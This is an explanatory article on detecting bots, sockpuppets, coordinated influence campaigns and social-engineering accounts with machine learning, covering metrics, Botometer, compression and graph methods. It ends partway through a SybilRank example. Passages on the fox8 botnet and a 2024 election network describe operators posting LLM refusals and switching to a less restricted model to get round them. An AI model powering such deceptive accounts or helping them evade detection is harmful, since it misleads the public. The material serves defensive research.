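# Machine-Learning Detection of Bots, Sockpuppets, Coordinated Campaigns and Social Engineering on Social Networks

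## The attacks and what a detector has to decide

People who run deceptive accounts on social networks usually do so to trick individuals into handing over money or secrets, pose as many people at once, or make an opinion look more popular than it is. Machine-learning detection is the attempt to find these accounts automatically. Most commonly, a program called a classifier learns from examples that people have labelled (as bot or human, for instance) and then sorts new cases into the same classes. Other programs need no labels and search for accounts whose behaviour is too similar to be a coincidence.

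This work belongs to a field called social cybersecurity. Mulahuwaish, Qolomany and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Social Cybersecurity*, distinguish it from ordinary cybersecurity, which protects computers, networks and data, by its focus on human behaviour and the manipulation of people. They date the field to the 2000s, when researchers first used social network analysis to study how cyber threats spread. Their survey also covers cyberbullying, spam and terrorist activity. Two narrower surveys deal more directly with fake accounts. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, classified more than 230 papers that each proposed a way to find bots, and Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues (2024), in *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior*, reviewed 84 papers on accounts that act together.

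### Four targets

Social engineering means deceiving a person into giving up information, access or money. One current version starts with a job advert. On 3 June 2026, security agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) issued a joint bulletin about Chinese intelligence officers who pose as recruiters (MI5, 2026). The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* gives the agencies' account of the method. The officers advertise for defence or foreign-policy analysts on sites such as LinkedIn and rank the résumés by likely access to sensitive information. They interview candidates by video and ask for a trial report on an innocuous subject such as international trade. They then request less public information for "the client" and move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app. Recruits receive between a few hundred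 and several thousand dollars per report, often from the account of someone they have never met. The Chinese embassy in London called the allegations "purely false", according to TechRepublic's *Chinese Spies Using LinkedIn, Job Sites to Recruit Western Workers* (2026).

Criminals practise social engineering on a much larger scale. In December 2026 Meta (2026), which owns Facebook and Instagram, reported removing over 1.8 million accounts in three months on suspicion of sextortion. Sextortion means threatening to publish someone's sexual images unless they pay.

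A bot is an account run wholly or mostly by software. Many bots are harmless, but malicious ones usually try to pass for people. *Digital Yard Signs* (Linvill and Warren, 2024) reports at least 686 accounts on X that used large language models (LLMs, the technology behind chatbots) to write replies under real users' posts about US elections. The accounts posed as conservatives and targeted Republican candidates in primaries and Democrats in general elections. *A New Brood* (Murray, Linvill and Warren, 2026) describes a later network, very probably from China, whose AI-assisted accounts claim to be Australian, American or Filipino.

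A sockpuppet is one of several accounts that a single hidden operator runs while pretending they belong to different people. "Vince Dimaano" appeared to be a young man who left three gushing comments for the Chinese embassy in the Philippines. Interaksyon's *How China waged an infowar against U.S. interests in the Philippines* reports that internal documents from a Manila marketing agency show the embassy was paying for the profile and others like it. Such a scheme may involve no automation, since an employee with a list of passwords can run it.

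Coordinated inauthentic behaviour means accounts acting together while deceiving others about who they are or about being connected. Facebook introduced the term in 2018. The usual example is an influence operation, an organised and covert attempt to sway public opinion, and Meta makes fake accounts central to its definition. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) adds that the company acts on the deception and the coordination, whatever the accounts post. DFRLab's *Two coordinated networks, one domestic, one foreign, target the same Philippine Facebook* (2026) describes two unrelated sets of fake profiles that left formulaic comments on the same activists' pages. One set, aligned with the Philippine state, accused the activists of links to communist insurgents. The other was part of Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese propaganda campaign, and used the comment sections to attack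 the Philippine president. An investigator who linked accounts only because they commented on the same pages would have merged two operations with opposite aims.

These four targets overlap. One network that Meta traced to Israel included 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. Its operators ran accounts for invented news outlets and activist groups. They also ran automated accounts that posted relevant, AI-written comments to push the main accounts up in people's feeds. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child". The commenting accounts were both bots and sockpuppets, and the whole network was coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

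### Automation, false identity, coordination and malice

"Bot", "fake" and "coordinated" describe different properties, and any of them can occur without the others, though their overlap can lead people to treat the terms as near-synonyms. A weather bot labeled as a bot posts automatically but deceives nobody. Volunteers in an open petition drive coordinate closely under their own names, perhaps posting the same link within the same hour.

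| Case | Automated | Hidden or false identity | Coordinated | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather bot that labels itself | yes | no | no | no |
| Open petition drive | no | no | yes | no |
| Dissidents organising under false names | no | yes | yes | no |
| Hate group posting under real names | no | no | yes | yes |
| Lone swindler with a fake profile | no | yes | no | yes |
| "Mother-Child" commenting accounts | yes | yes | yes | yes |

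Mannocci and colleagues give the example of Arab Spring protesters who concealed their identities to escape surveillance and reprisals. Their coordination was largely harmless, but it was inauthentic by the survey's definitions, so a detector that identified inauthentic coordination perfectly would flag these dissidents.

Automation also comes in degrees. Cresci describes "cyborgs", accounts that a person and a program run together, so neither "bot" nor "human" is a correct label. Malice is even harder to label because it depends on intent, which operators hide, and partly on who is judging, as when a boycott's supporters see it as activism and the company sees it as an attack.

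Platforms differ on what counts as a violation. In June 2020 teenagers on TikTok reserved large numbers of tickets for a Donald Trump rally in Tulsa and left the seats empty. Mannocci and colleagues recount that Facebook's head of security would not have treated the prank as coordinated inauthentic behaviour, since the teenagers used no fake accounts and did not set out to mislead Facebook's users. When Spamouflage campaigned against the Hong Kong democracy movement, Google and Twitter took accounts down as part of an influence operation, while Reddit judged the material low-quality and one-sided but within its rules. The correct answer for a detector therefore depends in part on which platform's policy it applies.

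For this reason Mannocci and colleagues split the work into two tasks. Detection finds a group of accounts that coordinate. Characterisation then assesses whether the group is authentic, how much harm it does, how tightly organised it is and how it changes over time. Separating the tasks helps prevent the common mistake of announcing an influence operation when a test has shown only that accounts coordinate.

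### What the detector examines

A detector can assess a single message, a conversation, an account, a pair of accounts or a group, and each requires different data.

A message classifier needs only the text, perhaps with its links and images. This works well for spam but poorly for the false recruiters, because real employers also request short papers on trade policy and suggest continuing on another app. The order of events, together with a payment from a stranger, reveals the scheme. A detector that works on conversations therefore needs the messages in sequence and some record of who sent which. It also loses access to the exchange once the recruiter moves it to an encrypted service.

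An account classifier uses the profile and its history: age, picture, followers, posts and posting times. It fails when there is no history, and accounts that hardly post or make friends give it almost no behaviour to analyse. Meta disabled more than 575,000 mostly dormant Facebook accounts that had been mass-produced, mainly in Pakistan, and were probably being stored for later scams. Meta found them partly through their names, which were strings of Hindi characters that no Hindi speaker would use, and partly through registration traces that only the platform can see.

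A detector decides whether two accounts are sockpuppets of one operator by comparing their writing or their patterns of activity. Group detection compares all the accounts at once. Mannocci and colleagues describe each action by its type, target, content and time. For a retweet, the target is the author of the original post and the content is the post itself. Given a list of users and their actions, some methods return a yes or no for each user, and others return clusters of similar users. The most informative methods return a network where each link's weight shows how strongly two accounts coordinate.

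Cresci found that researchers had moved steadily from detecting single accounts towards detecting groups, and that in 2018 new group detectors outnumbered new single-account detectors for the first time. The reasoning is that an operator can make one bot look human but has more trouble making a thousand look independent. However, group methods may miss a handful of loosely coordinated bots because they leave too little evidence, and can wrongly flag a crowd of very disciplined human fans as a botnet.

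### Scores, thresholds and errors

Building a classifier starts with labelled examples, and the labels are often unreliable. The builder turns each example into features, which are measurable properties such as posts per day. Investigators' reports suggest useful features. Alethea's *PromptPasta* lists accounts created in batches, reused profile pictures, identical replies and an absence of original posts. The Insider reported on a network in which a quarter of the posts appeared at more than 200 words a minute, which is faster than anyone types, though a person pasting in prepared text can easily exceed that rate. A single feature seldom settles a case, and training is meant to find how much weight each deserves in combination with the rest.

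During training, the program adjusts those weights until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. The builder then tests it on labelled examples held back from training, because a program can do well on examples it has already seen by memorising them.

The trained classifier gives each new account a score, typically between 0 and 1, with higher scores for accounts that look more like the malicious examples. A score of 0.8 does not necessarily mean an 80% chance that the account is malicious. Somebody must choose the threshold above which the system flags an account. A lower threshold flags more malicious accounts but also more innocent ones.

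Four counts describe the result. True positives (TP) are malicious accounts that the detector flags, and false negatives (FN) are malicious accounts that it misses. False positives (FP) are legitimate accounts that it flags by mistake, and true negatives (TN) are legitimate accounts that it leaves alone. The standard measures follow from these:

- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of malicious accounts that the detector flags.
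- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of legitimate accounts that it flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of flagged accounts that really are malicious.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either one is low.

Recall is calculated only from the accounts a detector should flag, and the false positive rate only from those it should not. Precision is calculated from both, so it depends on how many of each there are.

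### Why rare targets are hard

Suppose a detector with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate screens 1,000,000 accounts, of which 2% (the base rate) are malicious. It flags 18,000 of the 20,000 malicious accounts and 49,000 of the 980,000 legitimate ones. Its precision is therefore 18,000 / 67,000, or about 27%, so nearly three in four flagged accounts are legitimate.

Plain accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector classifies correctly, does not show this. It is 94.9% here, while a program that flagged nobody would score 98%.

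With base rate *b*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the general formula is:

precision = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

Keeping the same detector and changing only the base rate gives the following results per million accounts.

| Malicious share | Malicious accounts flagged | Legitimate accounts flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450,000 | 25,000 | 95% | 0.92 |
| 15% | 135,000 | 42,500 | 76% | 0.82 |
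| 2% | 18,000 | 49,000 | 27% | 0.41 |
| 0.2% | 1,800 | 49,900 | 3% | 0.07 |

The top row shows results from a test on a data set with equal numbers of bots and humans. A reader therefore needs to know the proportion of bots in a paper's test data before drawing any conclusion about a live platform from an F1 of 0.92.

Real base rates vary widely depending on where one looks. Cresci cites two old estimates, one that bots made up 15% of active Twitter accounts in 2017 and another from 2019 that 71% of the users mentioning trending US stocks were probably bots. At the 71% rate, the detector above would reach 98% precision.

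At 2% prevalence, raising the threshold can improve precision. Suppose this cuts recall to 60% and the false positive rate to 0.2%. The detector then flags 12,000 malicious accounts and 1,960 legitimate ones, for a precision of 86%, but misses 8,000 malicious accounts. A second check on the accounts flagged at the original threshold can also improve precision. If that check has the detector's original error rates and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, 16,200 malicious and 2,450 legitimate accounts remain flagged, and precision reaches 87%. Full independence is unlikely, because both checks will tend to flag the same unusual but legitimate users, such as a retired enthusiast who posts 200 times a day.

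The better choice depends on what happens to a flagged account. A precision of 27% may be tolerable if flagged users are asked to confirm a phone number, but it is clearly too low for a permanent ban.

False positives are a bigger problem when a sockpuppet detector compares pairs of accounts. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, and almost none of them share an operator. A detector that wrongly linked only one in a million unrelated pairs would still produce about 500,000 false links, so in practice investigators have to narrow down which accounts to compare.

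The same errors can also look large or small depending on the denominator. Meta estimated in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* that about one in ten content removals was a mistake, and that mistaken removals were less than one in a thousand of all pieces of content posted. These figures are for content, while those above are for accounts, but the relation is the same. The first figure implies a precision of about 90%, and the second is close to a false positive rate because most content is legitimate.

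### Distribution shift

All these calculations assume that the detector will be used on accounts like those in its test data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to develop a detector and the data it is now used on. Cresci points out that most machine-learning algorithms assume a stable environment in which nobody is trying to fool them. Neither assumption holds in bot detection. Three things can change, and each affects the error measures differently.

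Malicious accounts can change, which usually lowers a detector's recall. Cresci describes a classifier from the early 2010s built for a second generation of bots, which were better connected and less repetitive than the first. It detected them accurately but no longer worked when a third generation spread from 2016 onwards.

Legitimate users can also change their behavior, which changes the false positive rate even if attackers do nothing new. Suppose ordinary users start polishing their posts with an LLM, and the detector treats machine-written prose as a sign of a bot. If its false positive rate rises from 5% to 8%, it wrongly flags 29,400 more accounts in the million-account example, and precision drops from 27% to 19%.

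The base rate can also change while recall and the false positive rate stay the same, in which case precision changes as shown in the table above. This happens often because campaigns start and stop. Meta saw Doppelganger, a persistent Russian influence campaign, stop its daily activity for more than a month from late January 2026, then return in March with Hungary as a new target before its election. Every alarm in February from a detector tuned only to that campaign would have been false.

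Any of these cases can lower precision, so a team that watches only precision can't tell them apart. To find the cause, it has to label a fresh sample of accounts and measure recall and the false positive rate again. If only the base rate has changed, the scores still rank accounts as well as before, and a new threshold may be enough. If the accounts themselves have changed, the ranking may have become less accurate too, and the detector needs new training data or different features.

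## Judging single accounts by profile, behaviour and text

Researchers have changed the evidence that account classifiers rely on several times, usually because newer bots had stopped giving off the old signals.

### Four families of features

The historical example is Botometer, a public tool from Indiana University that began rating Twitter accounts in 2014. By 2020 it was handling more than half a million queries a day. *Detection of Novel Social Bots by Ensembles of Specialized Classifiers* (Sayyadiharikandeh, Varol and colleagues, 2020) describes its third version, which computed 1,209 features per account, and the fourth, which replaced it. Most of the features describe an account's profile, timing, content or contacts.

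Profile features include the account's age, biography length, picture and follower count. They are useful because people who register accounts in bulk rarely write a detailed profile for each one. Some profile signals are informative but rare. Ruhr University Bochum's *How Common Are Fake Profile Pictures on Twitter?* (2024) found AI-generated faces on 0.052% of almost 15 million Twitter accounts, or about 7,800. A detector that relied on such faces would miss bots that use stolen photographs.

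Timing features include the average gap between posts, how much that gap varies, and how activity spreads over the day. People sleep, work and get distracted, so their gaps are irregular, while a simple program keeps to a schedule, but so do press offices. In their criticism of Botometer, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser counted every American and German politician's account in their data as human. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues objected that media teams often run such accounts with scheduling software, so Botometer may have been right to flag some of them as bots.

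Content features count links, hashtags, adjectives, or positive and negative words. Many measure entropy, meaning how hard it is to predict the next item. Someone who sells one product using a few templates repeats the same words, so their posts have low entropy.

Contact features cover the accounts that a user follows (called "friends" on Twitter), those that follow back, and those that the user retweets or mentions. Fake followers, which exist to inflate a customer's audience, follow many accounts but attract few followers, so they have a high ratio of friends to followers.

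### From features to a score

Botometer calculated its score with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about features. For example, a tree might first check whether an account follows more than twenty others for each follower it has, then whether the gaps between its posts vary by less than a minute, and classify it as a bot if both are true.

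The training program chooses each question to make the two resulting groups as unmixed as possible, usually measured by Gini impurity. For a group in which a share *p* are bots, the impurity is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0 for a pure group and 0.5 for an even mixture. For example, if a group contains 50 bots and 50 people, a question that puts 40 bots and 10 people in one group and the rest in the other lowers the impurity from 0.5 to 0.32 in each. The program then repeats the search within each new group.

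A single tree tends to memorise its training examples. A forest combines many trees, each grown from a different random sample of accounts and limited to a random selection of features at each question, so their mistakes differ and partly cancel out. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues used 100 trees. If 83 of them classify an account as a bot, its raw score is 0.83. They then applied Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to labelled examples so that a score of 0.8 corresponds to roughly an 80% chance of being a bot. This holds only where bots are as common as they were in those examples.

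### Why Botometer turned to specialists

Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues measured how well random forests detect unfamiliar bots by training one on each of four labelled data sets and testing it on the other three. Precision usually dropped, and recall dropped further. Human accounts resembled each other across data sets and received low bot scores, but bots differed from one data set to another, and unfamiliar ones often scored low too.

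The 2017 data set cresci-17 contains three types of bot, and a different feature was most useful for recognising each.

| Type of bot | Most informative feature | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional spambot | Variation in how often adjectives appear | Posts mostly promote products |
| Social spambot | Entropy of the posts' emotional intensity | Posts attack or support political candidates |
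| Fake follower | Highest ratio of friends to followers | Account follows others in bulk |

Adding a few hundred examples of a new type to the old forest's training data does not help much. The third version had more than 67,000 training examples, and a question that sorts thousands of old spambots lowers Gini impurity far more than one that sorts a few hundred accounts of the new type. The old types therefore mostly determine the choice of questions.

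The fourth version combines a general forest, trained on all the bots and all the people, with specialist forests, each trained on a single type of bot and an equal number of people. The deployed version has six specialists: fake followers, spammers, self-declared bots, political "astroturf" accounts (which fake grassroots support), financial bots and a residual class. All the forests score the account, and the result comes from the most confident one.

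Suppose the general forest gives an account 0.30, which counts as a vote of 0.70 for "human". If the fake-follower specialist gives 0.85 and the other specialists give less, the fake-follower vote is the strongest and the account's score becomes 0.85. The old version would have left it at 0.30. If the highest specialist score were only 0.60, the general forest's vote would be stronger and the score would stay at 0.30. When a specialist's score is used, the user also sees which specialist gave it.

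On six test sets, the change raised average recall from 42% to 84%, precision from 52% to 64%, and F1 from 0.47 to 0.73. Two of the six sets shared some bots with the new version's training data, so the gain on unseen accounts is probably smaller. On a pooled test set of 9,432 bots and 8,862 people, recall rose from 77% to 86% and precision stayed at 70%, giving the new version an F1 of 0.77.

Judging by those pooled figures, the new version flagged about 39% of the accounts labelled human. Yet the deployed version reached an AUC of 0.99 in cross-validation, where it was tested on held-back accounts from the same collections it had trained on. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen bot scores higher than a randomly chosen person, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Sayyadiharikandeh and colleagues acknowledge that much depends on the choice of data, and warn that it is easy to pick examples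 that make any method look bad.

Specialists make updating easier, because when a new type appears, the maintainers can train one more forest and leave the rest alone. In a trial with up to 800 examples from an unfamiliar data set, adding a forest improved performance faster than retraining the whole third version.

### Writing behaviour as a string

Totals and averages don't record the order of events. An account that repeats four actions in the same order all day can have the same totals as one that does them in no particular order. In 2016 Cresci and colleagues proposed keeping the order by writing each account's history as a string of letters, one per action, which they called digital DNA.

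The simplest way to compare two such strings is to find their longest common substring, the longest unbroken run of letters that occurs in both. For a group, one can find the longest run shared by any two accounts, then by any three, and so on. As the number of accounts grows, the shared run shortens quickly among independent people but stays long among copies of one program.

Compression offers another comparison. A program such as gzip shrinks a file by replacing repeated material with short instructions to copy what came earlier, so a repetitive history shrinks more than a varied one. If C(*x*) is the compressed size of string *x*, and *xy* is the two strings joined end to end, the normalised compression distance between them is:

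NCD(*x*, *y*) = [C(*xy*) − min(C(*x*), C(*y*))] / max(C(*x*), C(*y*))

The distance is near 0 when knowing one string makes the other almost free to store, and near 1 when it does not help.

As a small example, let O stand for an original post, R for a retweet and P for a reply, and take twelve actions from each of two accounts:

- Account A: `ORRPORRPORRP`
- Account B: `PPOROPPRRPOO`

Their longest common substring is the four-letter `RRPO`. For compression, each new letter or copying instruction counts as one step. Account A's string takes five steps: a new O, a new R, a copy of that R, a new P, and one instruction to keep repeating those four letters. Account B's takes ten because little of it repeats. The joined string takes eleven, so the distance is (11 − 5) / 10 = 0.6.

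If account B is instead a second copy of A's program that started one action later, its history is `RRPORRPORRPO`. The two histories agree in only three of twelve positions, but their longest common substring is eleven letters, and the compression distance falls to (7 − 5) / 5 = 0.4. The gap between 0.6 and 0.4 is narrow because each history has only twelve actions.

*A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media* (Loru, Di Marco and colleagues, 2026) applies the distance to pairs of users' strings and links users whose strings are close. A user's string can hold actions, reshared accounts, links or the text of posts. The method needs no labelled examples and no language model, so it transfers easily to other platforms and to languages with few digital resources. The paper applies it to data from both YouTube and X.

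### Measuring how much an account changes

A bot's operator can change its behaviour to avoid detection or sell the bot for a new purpose. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) use these changes as evidence. They encode each account's history as two strings, one for actions and pauses and one for content such as text, links, hashtags and images. They then split the strings into segments, for instance by week, at long pauses or after every four actions, and measure how much each segment differs from the previous one or from everything before it.

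A simple version of this splits the letters for each of the two accounts above into blocks of four, counts the letters in each block, and calculates the cosine distance between the counts. The distance is 0 when the proportions are identical and 1 when the blocks have no letters in common. Account A scores 0 both times because its blocks are the same. Account B scores 0 and then 0.17.

An actual account yields many such distances. Ariyarathne and colleagues sort them into ten bins for actions and ten for content, and use the 20 resulting values as features for a classifier. They compared 32,056 bots with 42,773 human accounts from 14 labelled collections. The human distributions were similar across collections, with peaks between 0.1 and 0.3. Bots tended to change either hardly at all or drastically. A Russian troll account, for example, switched abruptly between natural-looking and repetitive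 phases.

Very little change in an account's behaviour suggests automation, but not malice. The Fox News account, for example, is similarly repetitive, presumably because a newsroom schedules its posts.

### The fox8 botnet

In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer describe a botnet they found that none of these individual signals would have exposed. ChatGPT refuses some requests with a stock reply that begins by identifying itself as an AI language model, and a careless operator may post the refusal without reading it. Yang and Menczer searched Twitter for the phrase "as an ai language model" between October 2022 and April 2023 and found 12,226 tweets from 9,112 accounts.

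In a random sample of 100 of these accounts, Yang and Menczer judged 76 to be people quoting or discussing ChatGPT. While checking the sample, they noticed that some of the suspicious accounts kept linking to the same three websites. The sites posed as news outlets, copied their articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install dubious software. All three domains were registered within two days in February 2023 and shared an IP address. Yang and Menczer then collected every account that linked to any of the sites, 1,140 in total, and named the network fox8 after one of the sites.

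Individually, the accounts looked ordinary. Most were more than seven years old. On average, they had 74 followers and followed 140 accounts, and they mixed original posts (26%), replies (36%) and retweets or quotes (38%). Many posted stolen selfies. Botometer's recall on them was close to zero.

As a group, the accounts looked much less natural. Nearly all had a similar number of followers within the botnet, whereas organic follower counts vary widely. They were also about twelve times as likely to reply to one another as the other accounts that had posted the phrase were. Ariyarathne and colleagues later found that the fox8 accounts' sequences of actions changed about as much as people's, but the make-up of their posts changed more than people's.

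The refusals showed some of the operator's instructions. Of 1,205 self-revealing tweets, 81% came from requests for harmful or hateful content and 12% from requests that ChatGPT could not carry out, such as opening a particular tweet. These percentages are weak evidence of what the bots posted overall, since harmless requests rarely produce a refusal.

Yang and Menczer expected more careful operators to filter out such replies or use models that refuse less. In June 2024, the operators of a 686-account network active in that year's US election switched from ChatGPT to Dolphin, a model with fewer restrictions, according to Axios' *AI is already making it easier to spread election lies* (2024). Linvill and Warren attribute over 130,000 posts to the network. Leaks still occur, and *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) uses leaked prompt instructions as evidence about another AI-driven influence campaign.

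### Detecting machine-written text

If operators stop making that mistake, a detector has to recognise machine-written text from the writing itself. Some methods look for a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern, such as a slight preference for certain words, that the model's owner has to embed. An operator who runs an open model can leave the watermark out, and paraphrasing weakens it. Other methods need only the text. Some train a classifier on human and machine writing, and others measure how predictable the words are to a language model. GLTR, for example, checks how high each word ranks among a model's guesses for that position, since machine text contains fewer unlikely words.

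Short posts are the main obstacle to detecting AI-generated text because a few words carry very little statistical evidence. OpenAI's 2023 detector required 1,000 characters on its website, and GPTZero required 250. The commercial detector Pangram still performs best on complete sentences totalling more than 100 words, according to *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026).

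Yang and Menczer tried two 2023 products, OpenAI's detector and GPTZero, on fox8. When they joined each account's tweets into one long text, most of these texts scored near zero on OpenAI's detector, perhaps because unrelated tweets do not read like a single document. GPTZero's scores were all near zero, even for tweets whose wording revealed that a language model had written them.

OpenAI's detector did better when Yang and Menczer bypassed its length limit, ran it on individual tweets and averaged the scores for each account. They tested this on fox8-23, a data set that pairs the 1,140 bots with 1,140 human accounts from older collections. The bots averaged 57.7 out of 100 and the humans 48.6. A threshold of 52.7 gave an F1 of 0.84, which is a best case because they chose the threshold on the same data.

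Yang and Menczer then applied the method to randomly sampled Twitter accounts from May 2023. Of 1,986 accounts with at least one usable tweet, it flagged 815, or 41%. They inspected the 250 highest scorers by hand and found only a few that seemed suspicious. Many had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the texts "Thank you" and "amen" each scored above 60.

Later researchers mostly trained their own detectors on social media posts. A common starting point is RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that developers can fine-tune (train further) to sort texts into classes. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) describes a RoBERTa detector trained on posts from X and tested on about 2,000 samples from other platforms, where its precision ranged from 0.87 to 0.97. Its developers favoured precision over recall, accepting more missed machine text in return for fewer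 false alarms. Attackers can also fine-tune a model to imitate the style of ordinary posts, and *When Detection Fails* (2025) examines this scenario.

*Synthetic Politics* (2025) notes that LLMs often do poorly at detecting LLM-written text "zero-shot", meaning without training examples for the task. The study instead used a RoBERTa model trained on 8,000 election claims written by people and by three open LLMs. For images, it used an LLM, GPT-4o, which reached an F1 of 0.96 on 1,200 AI-generated and 1,200 other images.

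Chen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Prevalence, Sharing Patterns, and Spreaders of Multimodal AI-Generated Content on X*, classified about 12% of images and 1.4% of texts in posts about the 2024 US election as AI-generated. The text figure is less reliable, because a detector that wrongly flagged just 1% of human texts would produce most of the 1.4% through errors alone. About 3% of the accounts that spread AI text produced 80% of it. Random errors would not readily explain this concentration unless the same few people kept triggering them.

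### Combining text with behaviour

Text alone is weak evidence, so newer systems combine it with profile and behaviour data. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), designed for LLM-driven bots, processes an account along two channels.

The text channel takes the written parts of the profile, such as the name, biography and location, and feeds them to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. GPT-2 turns them into a list of numbers that represents their meaning and style. The behaviour channel receives three kinds of numbers:

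- Profile counts and settings, such as followers, total tweets and privacy options.
- The compressed length of the account's O/R/P action string, and the ratio of compressed to original length. A repetitive string has a low ratio under this definition, although Wang and colleagues describe it as high.
- Scores from two machine-text detectors, GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT, for all the account's tweets. The system uses their average, spread, maximum and minimum, and the share of tweets above a threshold.

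A small neural network combines the two channels and outputs a probability for "human" and one for "LLM-driven bot". Wang and colleagues tested it on fox8-23 and on BotSim-24, a set of 1,906 bots and 1,000 people built around simulated LLM-driven bots. Accuracy was 98.5% on the first and 97.5% on the second. They also ran older methods on the same data and retrained TRACE-Bot with parts of its evidence removed. The F1 scores are:

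| Method | F1, fox8-23 | F1, BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital DNA | 0.808 | 0.489 |
| LMBot (a language model trained with network information) | 0.896 | 0.428 |
| TRACE-Bot, all evidence | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| TRACE-Bot, profile only | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| TRACE-Bot, tweets only | 0.835 | 0.795 |
| TRACE-Bot, interaction behaviour only | 0.874 | 0.447 |

The profile-only version matches the full system on fox8-23 and beats it on BotSim-24, which undercuts the claim that combining text with behaviour produced the high scores. The fox8-23 test also involved only 456 accounts. The full system and the profile-only version each misclassified seven, and the best competing method misclassified nine, so another random split could easily change the top ranking. Profile data may partly reveal which collection an account came from, one of several reasons to distrust near-perfect benchmark scores.

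The low scores are more informative. Without profile data, the order and regularity of an account's actions barely helped to detect the simulated bots, and scores estimating whether its text was machine-written were only moderately useful on either set.

A detector that combines evidence must also handle accounts where the evidence conflicts, such as one with fluent, human-looking posts but a suspicious set of contacts. Qian, Zhao and Niu (2026), in *CSC*, train separate models for text, profile, behaviour and network links. A score of 0.8 may mean different things in different models, so they use Platt scaling to make the scores comparable before taking a weighted average. Another small model uses the disagreement between scores to correct some borderline cases. When Qian and colleagues replaced selected bots' posts with similar human ones, the text model's performance fell sharply, but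 the combined score remained stable. The test shows that other evidence helps when the attacker has disguised only the text.

### From single messages to campaigns

A text detector that is too unreliable to judge a single message can still detect a burst of machine-written ones. Suppose it flags 5% of human messages and 60% of machine-written ones. If people post 1,000 messages about a topic in an hour, it will flag about 50 of them, and chance alone will usually keep the number between 36 and 64. If a campaign adds 100 machine-written messages, the expected total rises to 110, well above that range, even though nearly half of the flagged messages are still human. A campaign that adds only five messages contributes about three flags, too few to distinguish from chance variation.

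Grimme, Pohl and colleagues (2023), in *Lost in Transformation*, classified messages over time and found that unreliable classifiers could still detect campaigns, as long as the campaigns released a large amount of artificial content at the same time.

*Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026), published in *PLOS ONE* on 25 November 2026, tested detectors on GPT-written messages planted in streams of real posts, so the correct answers were known. RoBERTa performed best of the message detectors compared. The method then groups the detector's results by time window, user and topic. A time window can reveal a sudden burst, a user's history can reveal an account that relies on machine text throughout, and a topic can reveal many accounts pushing the same theme. In the planted scenarios, combining these views revealed clear traces of "micro-campaigns", small clusters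 of artificial messages that judging each post separately would not connect.

Grimme then applied the method to real posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing amounts of AI-generated content, along with coordinated activity across users, time windows and emerging topics. This is weaker evidence than the planted test, because nobody has a list of which election posts a machine wrote or which accounts worked together. Part of the increase may come from ordinary people who had started writing with AI. Concentration in particular accounts and hours makes a campaign more likely, but a news event can also prompt many people to post about the same topic at once.

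## Using the links between accounts

An operator controls everything in a fake account's profile, including its name, picture, posts and timing, but many of the account's links exist only if another user agrees. A Facebook friendship requires the other person to accept, and users on X choose whether to follow an account back. Strangers also decide whether to answer a bot's replies. An account's links therefore partly show how other users have responded to it.

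Early graph methods relied on a stronger assumption, that real people seldom connect with fake accounts. An operator can easily link ten thousand fake accounts to one another, but has to deceive a real person to gain each link outside the group. If the assumption holds, the network has a real region and a fake region with few links between them. Security researchers call the fake accounts Sybils and the links between the two regions attack edges.

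### Trust propagation

Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues (2012), in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services*, turned this assumption into a ranking method called SybilRank. They tried it at Tuenti, then Spain's largest social network, where all friendships were mutual. It has four steps:

1. Staff check a few accounts by hand, and the program divides a fixed amount of trust equally among those that prove real (the seeds).
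2. In each round, every account splits all its trust equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them. The program stops after a small number of rounds, which grows only with the logarithm of the number of accounts.
3. The program divides each account's trust by its number of friends.
4. It sorts the accounts by the result, and staff start inspecting from the bottom.

The rule for each round is:

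*T*ₖ(*v*) = sum of *T*ₖ₋₁(*u*) / deg(*u*) over all friends *u* of *v*

Here *T*ₖ(*v*) is the trust that account *v* holds after *k* rounds, and deg(*u*) is the number of friends account *u* has. If the total trust is 1, *T*ₖ(*v*) is also the probability that a random walk ends at *v* after starting at a random seed and moving to a random friend *k* times. A short walk seldom crosses into the fake region because few links lead there.

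In a small example, two triangles of friends, A-B-C and D-E-F, are joined by the single link C-D. A, B and C are real, the others are fake, and all the trust starts at A.

| Account | Friends | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 2 ÷ friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.417 | 0.208 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.083 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.056 |
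| E | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

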